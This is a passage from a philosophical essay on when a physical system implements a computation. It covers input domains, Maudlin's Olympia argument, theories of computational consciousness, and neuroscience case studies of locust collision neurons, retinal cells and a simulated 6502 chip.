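Wolpert and Korbel discuss how to keep the computation from being done in the encoding or decoding. An encoding could work out the answer and store it in the starting state, so the physical system would only have to preserve it. They suggest requiring that encoding and decoding take at most polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They worry that this limit could be too strict when the computation itself takes longer than that. For easy computations, it seems too lax. In the earlier turnstile example, we read the paper strip by running the automaton along it, one step per letter. This is well within polynomial time, but the person reading the strip does all the counting. For such cases, a better limit might be to let the decoder look at only a fixed number of the system's parts, however long the input is.

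### What has to come first

A thought experiment helps show what someone must fix in advance. Suppose we attach a heater to each side of a rock, run every combination of heater settings for ten minutes, and measure the temperature at the centre.

| Left heater | Right heater | Temperature at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 20°C |
| off | on | 26°C |
| on | off | 27°C |
| on | on | 33°C |

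Fixing the domain *D* does not limit which Boolean functions the rock implements if we can still choose the output labels afterward. *D* contains all four combinations of the two inputs, and we agree beforehand that "on" means 1. The four temperatures are different, so if we may label each one 0 or 1 after seeing them, the rock still implements all sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. For XOR, we label 26 and 27 as 1, and 20 and 33 as 0. Schweizer credits Bishop with a more general result, that Putnam's strategy can accommodate any finite set of counterfactuals that we settle in advance.

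If we announce before the experiment that any temperature above 30°C counts as 1, only AND fits, whereas with a threshold of 25°C, only OR would have fit. The claim that the rock computes AND isn't trivial, even if it seems odd, because a thicker rock might never have reached 30°C.

Fixing the labels but leaving the domain open fails too. Take a box that ignores its inputs and prints 0 or 1 at random, and test it on twenty inputs. It will agree with any function we name on about ten of them. If we then declare those ten to be the domain *D*, the box has matched the function on every input in *D*, but we have learned nothing. If we had fixed the labels, the function and a domain of all twenty inputs first, the box would have had about one chance in a million (1 in 2²⁰) of passing. With a domain of one input, its chance would have been one in two. So the size of a domain stated in advance is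 a rough measure of how strict a test a claim of implementation must pass, at least when each output could easily have been different.

### What could settle the domain

For a manufactured device, the designer's purpose is the obvious way to fix the specification. Schweizer objects that such purposes exist only for human observers. That may be true of purposes, but it is a historical fact that an engineer wrote a data sheet before a factory made the chip. The document also need not be written by a human. Wolpert and Korbel imagine people discovering an alien computer with its instruction manual, from which they could learn the right encoding in advance.

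People often use devices in ways their designers didn't intend. Engineers developed graphics chips to draw images, and researchers now train neural networks on them. Schweizer thinks use separates interesting mappings from worthless ones, because a useful mapping lets us read off something we didn't put into it. Nobody can learn anything from the WordStar wall without first running WordStar elsewhere. In *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation*, Konkoli also emphasises practical use, and looks for an algorithm to identify which automaton a physical system "naturally" implements. But a device can have several users, who may care about different inputs.

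For living things, many philosophers appeal to natural selection. On this view, a brain region's domain would be the inputs it evolved to handle. Schweizer replies that "selection" is a metaphor. Some traits arise by chance and their owners leave more offspring, and he thinks theorists project the idea of what a trait is *for* onto this process. Campbell and Yang similarly call it "heroic" to assume that someone will produce an adequate theory of objective biological functions. The view is also hard to apply in practice, because there is no record of which inputs a brain region evolved to handle.

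Some engineers use artificial evolution to design circuits. They generate many candidates, score each on a task, and vary the best. *Evolved Computing Devices and the Implementation Problem* describes the resulting devices as showing the required behaviour although, in general, nobody understands how or why. The inputs used for scoring form a definite domain, which the engineers chose before the circuit existed. Scores on those inputs don't directly measure performance on any others, so this selection history supports only a claim about the inputs used, or a further hypothesis about similar ones.

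The system's usual environment could also be used to specify the inputs, but it only determines how often each one arrives. Some arrive hourly and others once a century, and we have to choose the cut-off. The environment also changes while the system stays the same. Hemmo and Shenker argue that interaction with the environment cannot single out one computation, because trying to do so leads to an endless regress. Their argument is about how physical states are labelled, and on that point it seems right, since the environment is itself a physical system whose states we can group in many ways. The environment could still determine which voltages arrive at a gate, even if it can't determine what they mean.

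Researchers often start from the question they want to answer. Curtis-Trudel says that their choice of scheme depends on how they already describe the phenomenon, which techniques they have, and what standards they accept. The same could hold for their choice of inputs. Someone who wants to know why drivers misjudge distances in fog has to include foggy scenes among the inputs. Wolpert and Korbel describe how some neurobiologists set an animal a task and try to infer the brain's algorithm from the animal's response, which presupposes that the brain is optimised for that task. They add that for most natural systems we have no such objective to rely on.

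These grounds can conflict, and there seems to be no general reason to rank one above the rest. Any of them can fix the specification if someone applies it before looking for a mapping, but they suit different purposes. A buyer comparing chips needs the inputs the chips were designed to handle. An investigator studying why a machine failed needs the inputs it actually received, including those its designers never considered. Explanatory interest is the most flexible ground and the easiest to abuse, because a researcher can revise her question after seeing which inputs fit the mapping.

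### Is implementation a matter of interest?

Schweizer concludes that physical computation is a matter of human convention and not a natural kind. Defenders of counterfactual conditions say that a real implementation must also handle inputs it never receives. In one of his arguments, Schweizer asks how many such inputs it must handle. A pocket calculator that accepts six digits can't add a million and a million. Every physical device has a limit like this, so he thinks that any line between genuine and false implementations depends on our purposes. Sometimes we care about only one run, and he holds that a device can *perform* a computation on one input without implementing the whole formalism.

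Like the quus argument, this objection works well against the unqualified claim that the calculator implements addition, but it is much weaker once we state the domain. We then don't have to call the device an approximate adder or decide how many inputs are enough. A claim about a single run is also true or false, though very few observations could refute it.

Schweizer also contrasts computers with kidneys. He says that whether an organ is a kidney is objective, because we define its function by its effects on blood and waste products, whereas a computer's inputs are symbols that need an outside interpreter. But once someone has stated a labelling scheme, the inputs are physical conditions too, such as 5 volts on the left wire. Anyone with a voltmeter can then measure the output, and may find that the person who chose the scheme was wrong about which function the gate computes.

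Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, takes a position between Searle's and the realist's. He holds that computers literally compute, but that they do so because someone has assigned labels to their internal states, so computing is not intrinsic to them. We can say the same about inputs. People choose *D*, but they don't choose whether *S* implements *C* over *D* under *L*, just as a passenger can choose a frame of reference but not her speed in it.

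Schweizer and the relationalist disagree less than the labels "anti-realist" and "realist" suggest. Schweizer accepts that predictive success is objective and that our machines really are reliable. They differ mainly over whether a fact that we can state only after making some choices should be called a fact about the system.

Schweizer has the better argument about error, however, and it builds on Kripke's point about malfunction. He imagines a device that passes 50,000 tests of addition but, because of a hidden mechanical fault, gives answers that aren't the sums for larger numbers. If we state the domain, we can say that the device matches addition on the tested inputs and doesn't on the larger ones, but neither fact makes the later answers mistakes. They are mistakes only if they violate a specification the device was supposed to meet, and what it was supposed to do depends on somebody's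 standard.

### Different contexts, different classifications

Curtis-Trudel raises an objection to his own view. If labels and domains depend on context, people in different contexts may classify the same systems differently. Suppose the best schemes for digital computers group states by their electrical properties, while the best schemes for brains group them partly by their chemistry. Brains may then not compute under the first kind of scheme, and laptops may not compute under the second. He replies that we should stop expecting a classification that holds in every context, and that when computers are the topic, it is enough to be able to tell them from rocks. He admits that scientists may sometimes talk past each other, and recommends that they state their schemes and aims.

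The advice to fix a specification before the mapping works well for input domains. If two laboratories never set both inputs of a gate to 1, one might call it OR and the other XOR without either being mistaken. Once they write down their domains, they can see which test they both missed. If they share a domain and a labelling and still disagree, one of them has made a measurement error.

Comparing different kinds of system, such as a brain region and a computer program, is harder. The two can compute the same function under different labelling schemes as long as the domain is also the same, so a cognitive scientist who claims that they do has to state the domain in terms that apply to both, such as numbers or images, rather than volts or chemical concentrations. She also has to justify each scheme separately, because otherwise a critic could invent a third scheme under which a rock computes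 the function too. This burden seems reasonable for someone comparing two methods of recognising faces. It is less satisfactory if computing the right function is supposed to be enough for having a mind, since whether something has a mind should not depend on who is asking.

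## Whether consciousness could depend on the inputs considered

It isn't a problem if a logic gate fits OR and XOR equally well over some set of inputs. But whether someone has a toothache doesn't depend on which stimuli a scientist has decided to study. If having a toothache consists in implementing some computation, and a system implements a computation only over a set of inputs, then whether she has one does seem to depend on which set is chosen.

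Computationalists, who hold that running the right computation is enough for experience, have two choices of inputs that don't look arbitrary. The first is the set of inputs the system actually receives during the experience. The system then has to match only one sequence of states, and Putnam's method can match almost any such sequence to almost any object. The second is the set of all inputs the system could receive. What someone feels now would then depend on how her brain would have responded to inputs it never received. Any set in between needs a reason for drawing the line there, and a designer's intentions or a researcher's question seem the wrong kind of reason for a pain to exist.

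### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, attacks the second option. He argues that a computationalist needs the first two of the following claims, that the third is very plausible, and that they cannot all be true:

1. For any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program that produces it in every machine that runs the program on the right data, for as long as the run lasts.
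2. Only a system that performs a nontrivial computation can have an experience.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity that takes place in it during that period.

His argument begins with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the toothache program. Her memory is a row of water troughs, each storing one binary digit by being full or empty. We run her once on the right data and note which trough she visits at each step. Then we rearrange the troughs so that on this run she visits them in order from left to right. If she returns to an earlier trough, we add a second one at the later position and join the two with a pipe. Klara still runs the same program, as long as she has a map of the changes.

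Next we replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row carrying a hose. Where Klara emptied a trough, the arm hits a rod that opens the drain. Where she filled one, the arm pours in water, and where she left one alone, a barrier deflects the water. The troughs go through the same changes as before, but the arm would make the same movements whatever they contained. Maudlin concludes that the arm isn't processing any information.

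The last step makes the machine sensitive to other data. We put a float in each trough, latch it at the level recorded on the original run, and chain it to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy still, in the state Klara was in when she reached that trough. The arm releases each latch as it passes. If the water is at the recorded level, the float stays still. If not, the float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over while another chain stops the arm. Maudlin calls the machine Olympia, after a character in E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*.

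A much simpler program, which empties every full trough and fills every empty one, shows how the parts work together. Suppose we recorded it on three troughs.

| Trough | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded contents | full | empty | full |
| What the arm does | opens drain | pours water | opens drain |
| Float latched | up | down | up |

If trough 2 is full on a later run, the program requires emptying it, but the arm alone would pour water into it. In Olympia, the float in trough 2 rises and starts the second copy of Klara, which empties the trough and continues the program correctly from there.

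When the full-sized Olympia runs on the original data, the floats stay still, the chains hang slack, and no gear turns in any copy of Klara. Olympia is still running the toothache program, because the machine would have responded correctly to any other data. The first claim therefore implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm without the copies of Klara has none. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by the third claim they must have the same experience.

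In the four-place notation, the arm matches the program over a domain containing one set of data, and the copies of Klara extend the match to every other set. They contribute nothing else on the original run, so asking whether they can affect the toothache means asking whether experience can depend on inputs that don't arrive.

Maudlin says that, for all he knows, water troughs could have toothaches, so his argument doesn't rely on their being the wrong material for a mind. He also rules out Putnam's kind of labeling, such as counting "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" as a state of a rock.

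### Machinery that never acts

A computationalist could reject the third claim and accept that experience depends partly on what a system would do. Maudlin tries to show how much else the computationalist would then have to accept. Suppose we hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, touching nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam against the metal. Olympia therefore no longer runs the program, and her toothache should vanish, although nothing that happens during the run has changed. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. The toothache should stop on the run when they become too weak to pull out the blocks, even though nothing ever pulls on the chains.

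He gives a similar example about brains. Researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing pattern. Between the recordings, a connection that played no part in either pattern was cut. Most people would infer that the person had the same experience twice, but the computationalist has to allow that she may have been conscious the first time and not the second.

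One might answer that a severed connection or an extra piece of metal is a physical difference, so it could unmysteriously make a difference to experience. Maudlin replies that removing pins from a pinball machine that the ball never comes near changes what would have happened if we had launched the ball differently, but not what does happen. This example shows that two systems can differ in their dispositions while their activity is the same, but not that experience depends on activity alone. For that claim, Maudlin relies on pains being events with definite times, and on evidence that stimulating a brain area produces an experience at that moment. He allows that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than pain, though he finds it almost as odd that a piece of metal could determine whether Olympia solves a problem intelligently.

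These cases make the computationalist's position harder to defend, but they don't refute it. She has to accept changes in experience that nobody, including Olympia, could detect during the run. Olympia's words and movements would be the same.

### Bishop's robots

A computationalist might distrust her intuitions about a machine as strange as Olympia, but Bishop reaches a similar conclusion with a more ordinary robot. Suppose that the robot sees red because its controller runs the right program, and that we know every input it will receive in the next minute. We can work out which of the program's rules the controller will use, delete one of the others, and run the robot again on the same inputs. If there are a thousand unused rules, we can make a thousand further robots, each with one rule fewer than the last. They all go through the same states and behave the same way, but the final robot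 has only the rules it uses on these inputs.

If the final robot still sees red, following the trace is enough to produce that experience. Bishop's weaker version of Putnam's theorem implies that every open system also follows that trace under some labelling. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) call this argument "Dancing with Pixies" and conclude that, if computationalism is true, rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy would be conscious. If the final robot does not see red, the experience must have faded or stopped somewhere in the series, although each deletion removed only a rule the controller was never going to use.

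Chalmers replies that the deletions change the robot's organisation even though they don't change what it does during the minute. He holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He supports this with a thought experiment in which silicon parts gradually replace someone's neurons, arguing that her experience could hardly fade while she functioned exactly as before. But each silicon part would respond to *any* input as the neuron it replaced would have, whereas each of Bishop's deletions removes a response. Chalmers can therefore accept that experience fades along Bishop's series.

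The two series do seem different. Fading is hard to believe in the silicon case because it would require a clear-headed person to keep sincerely reporting bright red while seeing something duller. The final robot isn't clear-headed in this way. It has no rule for responding to a blue ball, so its report of red is poor evidence of what it sees. The experience also doesn't have to end at a single deletion, just as there is no single hair whose loss makes a man bald. But Chalmers's reply relies on a wide input domain, so it doesn't help with Maudlin's complaint that unused parts shouldn't matter.

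### Klein's dispositions

Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep computationalism without requiring unused parts. The difficulty, as he describes it, is that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. He therefore explains implementation in terms of dispositions. A disposition, such as the fragility of a glass, concerns what would happen, but it belongs to the object as it is now and doesn't require a second machine standing by. On Klein's theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the computing material, so computation needs no extra structure, and a system can implement a program running on some inputs but not on others.

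This makes a small input domain defensible. Suppose Klara is missing a gear needed only for data she isn't reading. She can still implement the program on her present data, because the gears that are turning have the right dispositions. The arm seems not to implement it, because nothing disposes the arm to act differently if a trough contains the wrong amount of water. So we can restrict the domain to what actually happens without counting everything that follows the trace as an implementation. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also thinks that computationalism survives, and accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

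A dispositional theory must still specify which pieces of material have the dispositions. We can build an OR gate from two switches side by side, so current flows if either is closed. If the first is closed and the second is open, no current flows through the second. Removing it would leave the current unchanged, but the gate would then only copy its first input. If we treat the whole gate as one piece, it is disposed to compute OR, but if we treat each switch as a separate piece, the second is as idle as a copy of Klara. Ordinary computers have many such parts, so a computationalist can't dismiss idle machinery as a peculiarity of Olympia.

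### Lerchner's mapmaker

Maudlin and Bishop are concerned with what a machine would do on other inputs. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, raises a prior objection about how physical states are labelled as computational ones. He argues that only an agent who already has experiences, whom he calls a mapmaker, can divide continuous physical quantities into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation presupposes a mind and so cannot produce one. In his view, a computer can *simulate* consciousness by imitating behaviour, but a system must have the right physical constitution to *instantiate* it. He allows that an artificial system might have that constitution, though its program would not be the reason it was conscious.

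He thinks adding a body doesn't help. As Bishop and Nasuto explain the argument, a robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, and a converter that engineers have calibrated turns the voltages into digits. The program handles only the digits, so it is as cut off from the world as before.

If Lerchner is right, computationalism is false, so no choice of inputs could make a program conscious and the computationalist's dilemma does not arise. Lerchner also thinks that an account of what computation is would be enough to judge whether AI systems are sentient. In his view, requiring a finished theory of consciousness first, as many people do, postpones the question indefinitely and deepens what he calls the "AI welfare trap".

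The argument works against anyone who thinks experience depends on what symbols mean to an observer. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept it to that extent. They discuss Lerchner's example of a single sequence of voltages that we can read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one reading. But they point out that although calling a voltage "1" is a convention, the voltage opens the next transistor whatever we call it. Bishop and Nasuto quote Kanai making the same point, that a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker.

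Bishop and Nasuto reply that "the right causal organisation" still describes a type of system, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. This objection seems to apply equally to their own view. They believe that consciousness requires a metabolism through which an organism continually produces and maintains itself, and "self-maintaining metabolism" also describes a type. If an organism can belong to that type before anyone classifies it, a machine can also have a type of causal organisation before anyone classifies it.

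### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai ask what a computational property would have to be like for consciousness to depend on it, without claiming that any particular machine is conscious. They set two conditions. The property must stay the same under *relabelling*, which means renaming a system's variables without altering its dynamics. It must also consist in an organisation of parts that constrain one another, which researchers can reveal by changing one part and observing the others. A recording of a brain fails the second condition, because changing one frame doesn't affect the next.

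They then separate three decisions that critics such as Lerchner run together:

| Decision | Example | Ma and Kanai's view |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | whether 5 volts is called 1 or 0 | arbitrary |
| Partition | where the system ends, which variables describe it, which interventions to allow | chosen by theory, but evidence can count against it |
| Grain | how finely to distinguish states | fixed by the system's dynamics, once the partition and a criterion are given |

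They think a partition, unlike a label, can be wrong, because an experimenter may fail to find the effects it predicts. So they conclude that causal organisation doesn't depend on an observer, even though our descriptions of it do.

A property that survives relabelling can still depend on the input domain, because changing the domain is not a relabelling. The domain belongs in the second row, with the allowed interventions. Ma and Kanai admit that a system does not select its own boundary or interventions, and they claim independence from observers only once researchers have made a well-supported choice. Experiments also constrain the choice of domain less than they constrain other parts of the partition, because an experiment that supports a claim over a large domain never counts against the same claim over a smaller one.

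The domain can also affect the third decision. Ma and Kanai mention *effective information* as one criterion for choosing a grain. It measures how much we learn about a system's next state by setting its present state at random. For a gate that makes no errors, effective information is the entropy, or average unpredictability, of its output when every allowed combination of inputs is equally likely. We can calculate it for Shagrir's gate P, which computes AND or OR depending on whether medium voltages count as 0 or 1.

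| Grain | All pairs allowed | Pair (high, high) excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high kept apart | 0.99 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Medium grouped with high (OR) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Medium grouped with low (AND) | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

The criterion selects the three-level description if we allow every pair of inputs, and OR if we exclude the pair in which both are high. The gate is the same in both cases, and its dynamics determine which description the criterion selects, but only relative to the inputs we allow.

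A sequel, Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), gives a more formal account. It starts from an earlier definition, which treats two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of inputs. This definition ignores how states are labelled, but which states it merges depends on which inputs are possible. For example, a turnstile's "locked" and "unlocked" states count as one if coins are the only inputs, because nobody ever tests the arm, but as two if people can also push. Kanai and Ma accept that the definition gives a fixed answer only once someone has chosen the inputs and outputs.

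Kanai and Ma also think that the definition ignores too much of what happens inside a system, since it treats a lookup table as equivalent to any mechanism with the same outputs. So they add internal interventions and measurements. Their example is a machine with two binary registers, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. At each step *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes the old *x* XOR *u*. A table of outputs can imitate the machine for every sequence of inputs, but it has no part that we could reset to change *y* and everything that follows from it. They call the interventions and inputs that count "admissible", and say that these must belong to the system's own physical organisation. This would remove the need to choose a set of inputs if we could tell from the physics alone which inputs are admissible, but they don't give a general test for that.

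Kanai and Ma do apply their theory to Olympia. They argue that a part that is idle on the actual run does not belong to the system's present causal structure, so the copies of Klara don't count. The registers *x* and *y* do count, because the machine reads and writes them at every step. This criterion excludes Olympia's spare machinery, but it would also exclude the open switch in the OR gate. The gate would then compute OR when the second switch is closed and copy its first input when the second switch is open, so its causal structure would depend on its current input. Kanai and Ma could instead count every part that is active on *some* admissible input. The open switch would then belong to the gate, but the copies of Klara would also belong to Olympia, because other data would activate them. Their criteria remove the dependence on labels, but the computationalist still has the same two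 options as before.

Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends on this kind of causal organisation, then a simulation with the same organisation as a brain has the same experiences. Someone who denies that the simulation is conscious must therefore name the relevant structure it lacks. Ma and Kanai apply similar reasoning to AI welfare. They recommend asking whether a system's reports about itself are connected to the right internal organisation, rather than relying on what it says.

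### Schweizer's rejection of sufficiency

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, rejects the assumption, shared by everyone else in this dispute so far, that a very liberal account of implementation would refute a computational theory of mind. He keeps the simple mapping account and grants that a bucket of water implements whatever program the human mind runs. The bucket would have a mind only if implementing that program were sufficient for having one, and he denies that it is.

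He finds it a strange premise for a science. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. They classify things by degree and usefulness, and settle borderline cases partly by convention. He thinks minds are similar, with no sharp line on the evolutionary continuum from amoebas to people. A theory of mind should therefore begin with what needs explaining, such as learning a language, making plans and playing games by rules. The bucket does none of these things, so psychologists have nothing to explain about it, whatever program it implements.

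This makes the choice of inputs much less of a problem for abilities. We expect someone who can speak a language to handle many sentences but not all, and it does no harm if psychologists have to decide how many are enough. Schweizer's account is less convincing for pain. He treats a mind as a collection of cognitive capacities, and rejects the idea that having a mind is an intrinsic property of certain arrangements of matter. Someone who thinks a toothache is simply there or not will object that usefulness to science can't settle whether it is there, just as she objected to a choice of domain.

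Computation could be necessary for consciousness even if it isn't sufficient. Bishop and Nasuto describe Chrisley's comparison with motor racing. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, since the team also needs a skilled driver and a good strategy, but the car may still be an essential part of one winning combination. Computation could similarly contribute to consciousness alongside a body or a metabolism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes would then be wholly responsible for consciousness and the computational description would add nothing. If Chrisley is right, though, a theory of consciousness would still have to specify which computation is needed, and over which inputs.

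## What circuits in brains compute, and for which stimuli

Neuroscientists often say that a cell or a brain region computes a particular function. They have no design specification for it, so they present stimuli, record the responses and look for a function that fits. Their evidence covers only those stimuli, even if they intend the function to apply to a much larger input domain.

### A locust neuron that multiplies

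A locust has a large neuron on each side of its brain that fires when something approaches on a collision course. A second neuron relays each impulse to the nerve centres that control jumping and flight. For *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*, Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999) recorded from the second neuron while locusts watched dark squares expand on a monitor, as if the squares were flying at the right eye.

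Let *l* be half the width of the square, *v* its speed and *t* the time left before collision. The square is then at a distance *vt*, so the angle *θ* that it fills in the locust's view satisfies

tan(*θ*/2) = *l*/(*vt*).

Only the ratio *l*/*v* matters, because a square that is twice as large and twice as fast produces the same images. Gabbiani and colleagues used ratios from 5 to 50 milliseconds, which covers objects 12 to 28 centimetres wide moving at 2 to 10 metres a second.

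The firing rate rose as the square grew, reached a peak and then fell. In 15 neurons, the time from the peak to the collision was almost exactly a straight-line function of *l*/*v*, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00:

time from peak to collision = *α*(*l*/*v*) − *d*.

So at time *d* before the peak, the collision was *αl*/*v* away and the square was at a distance *αl*. At that distance tan(*θ*/2) = 1/*α*, whatever the square's size or speed. In one neuron *α* was 4.7 and *d* was 27 milliseconds, so the peak always came 27 milliseconds after the image reached 24 degrees. In other animals this threshold angle was between 15 and 40 degrees.

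Gabbiani and colleagues then looked for a formula that would produce these peaks. They assumed that the firing rate depends only on the size of the image and how fast it is growing, *d* milliseconds earlier. If *r* is the rate of growth, their answer is

firing rate = *g*(*r* × *e*^(−*αθ*)),

where *g* converts the product into impulses per second. Growth excites the neuron and size inhibits it. Strictly, then, the neuron doesn't multiply size by speed. It multiplies the rate of growth by a quantity that shrinks as the image gets larger.

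The timing of the peak did not change when the group dimmed the background, reduced the contrast or warmed the animals from about 21°C to 33°C. When Gabbiani and colleagues cut the monitor's refresh rate from 200 to 67 images a second in five animals, the peak didn't move in three, came slightly earlier in one and slightly later in the other. This counts against critics' suggestion that the monitor caused the peak because the image jumps by larger steps as it expands.

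The product formula fit the data less well. If it were exactly right, one curve *g* would fit every value of *l*/*v*, but the curve was steeper for large or slow objects. For small or fast ones, the neuron fired more after the peak than before it at the same value of the product. Separate curves for the rise and the fall at each ratio gave satisfactory fits in 13 of the 15 neurons. The evidence that the neuron signals a threshold angle is therefore stronger than the evidence that it computes this particular product.

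### Other functions that fit

An object approaching at constant speed is a rather special stimulus, because the size of its image determines how fast the image grows:

*r* = (2*v*/*l*) sin²(*θ*/2).

In all of these experiments, the image was growing at between 100 and 1,000 degrees a second when it was 24 degrees wide. The experiments don't show how the neuron responds to a 24-degree image growing at 10 degrees a second.

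The timing of the peak doesn't show that growth matters. The product in the formula for *r* above is largest when tan(*θ*/2) = 1/*α*, but a neuron that responded only to image size, and most strongly at 24 degrees, would peak at the same moments. The height of the peak is better evidence for the product, since smaller or faster objects usually produced higher peaks.

Bermúdez i Badia, Bernardet and Verschure (2010), in *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*, built a rival model whose simulated cells only add their inputs and apply thresholds, without multiplying. The model's response to an approaching object comes from how several layers of these cells are connected. On the standard stimuli, its firing had a correlation of 0.98 with the product formula. The model also worked on a fast robot, where 87.8% of its collision detections came between 20 centimetres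 and a metre from a wall.

The two models make different predictions for an image that grows at a constant rate. With *r* fixed, the product can only fall, and for *α* = 4.7 it falls by about two thirds as the image grows from 10 to 24 degrees. The network model still predicts a peak at the preferred size. According to Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues, an earlier experiment with such images found a fast rise, a peak and a slower decline, which seems to favour their model, but they think more precise measurements are needed. They conclude that the standard stimuli don't constrain the choice of model enough. Keil (2015), in *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties*, added another model, which reproduces many of the neuron's responses by pooling noisy channels that each have a threshold.

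Researchers can also look inside the neuron. A slide rule multiplies by adding logarithms, and a neuron could do the same if it then took an exponential:

*e*^(log *r* − *αθ*) = *r* × *e*^(−*αθ*).

*Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree* (Jones and Gabbiani, 2012) reported that the logarithmic step occurs in the branches where the neuron receives its inputs. The exponential step is less exact. When Gabbiani's laboratory measured how voltage near the start of the axon turns into firing, a third-power function fitted best in seven of ten neurons.

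This evidence supports the view that the neuron as a whole multiplies, but the place where the signals merge can still be described as either adding or multiplying. Fresco and colleagues suggest that what happens before and after the merger determines which description applies. They speculate that addition might apply instead during a different visual task, such as watching an object recede. If so, what that part of the neuron computes would depend on what the locust is looking at, though nobody has shown this.

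*Responses of a locust visual interneuron* (2025) describes recordings from the relay neuron with a wider set of stimuli, in which objects moved along 33 paths. Some moved straight towards the locust, some moved across its view and some switched from one to the other. An approaching object produced a peak near the time of collision. When an object stopped approaching and moved sideways, the peak came near the turn, whichever way the object went next. Objects that only moved across the view also produced peaks, although fewer locusts responded when these objects were in front. A product of growth and size might still fit these responses, since an image stops growing quickly when the object turns aside. But the rule that the peak marks a fixed angle comes from direct approaches, and an animal that relied on it for every moving object would often be wrong.

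### Noise and natural scenes in the retina

Researchers who study the retina have also disagreed about what its cells compute because they used different images. Fresco and colleagues quote a 1966 report by Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson that signals from the light receptors "add linearly" before they affect X cells, a type of output cell in a cat's eye. The two also found other cells, now called Y cells, that don't simply add these signals. They could tell the two types apart because they used striped patterns, in which some parts of the image get brighter while others get darker.

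Many later experiments used white noise, a flickering checkerboard in which each square is light or dark at random. Researchers can average the images that came just before each impulse to map which parts of the view excite a cell and which inhibit it. They build a model that weights each point of an image according to this map, adds the weighted values and converts the total into a firing rate. In this model, the cell computes a single weighted sum followed by a threshold.

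Models of this kind often predict a cell's responses to new white noise well, but predict its responses to natural scenes much less well. Multilayer models fitted to natural scenes usually do better. Researchers using them arrive at a different account, in which a cell combines many small units, each with its own threshold, and may pick out features such as an object moving against its background.

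Both accounts could come from the same cell. For example, suppose the cell adds signals from two neighbouring regions, each of which sends a signal when it gets brighter and nothing when it gets darker. A contrasting model adds the two changes in brightness first, then applies the threshold to the sum.

| Change in the two regions | Cell | Single-sum model |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
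| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two differ only when one region brightens and the other darkens. This never happens if every square of the checkerboard covers both regions, so the single-sum model fits perfectly. The model fails when the edge of a leaf moves between the regions.

Unlike descriptions of logic gates, models of cells never fit perfectly, so researchers choose the model with the smallest average error. That average depends on how often each stimulus appears. If opposite changes make up 1% of the images, the single-sum model fits very well, and if they make up half, it fits poorly, even though both sets contain the same four kinds of stimulus. So whether a cell approximately computes a function depends on how often each input appears as well as on which inputs are in the domain.

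### Three video games

Nobody knows for certain what the locust neuron or a retinal cell computes, so we can't check whether the methods used to study them give the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers already understood. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

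Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to a chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. They counted the chip as unable to run a video game if it didn't draw the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
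| None | 1,565 |

The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". They also doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

Suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries a 1 into the highest digit. A game that needs such a sum while starting up will fail without the transistor, and a game that doesn't will run normally. The transistor then seems specific to the first game, but only because of the numbers that game's programmers used.

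The classification also depends on how many games are tested. With only one game, no transistor could have seemed specific to a game. If we added a fourth, some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing might turn out to be necessary, and some of the 1,560 that seemed essential might not be, but neither group could grow. The classification also depends on using the first frame as the test, because a transistor needed only later in a game counts as having no effect.

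Forcing any one of those 186 transistors on does stop one of the three games and leave the other two running. This shows which game needs the transistor, but not what the transistor computes. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation at every step. An experimenter would then know which inputs reached the adder and could compare its outputs with the correct sums.

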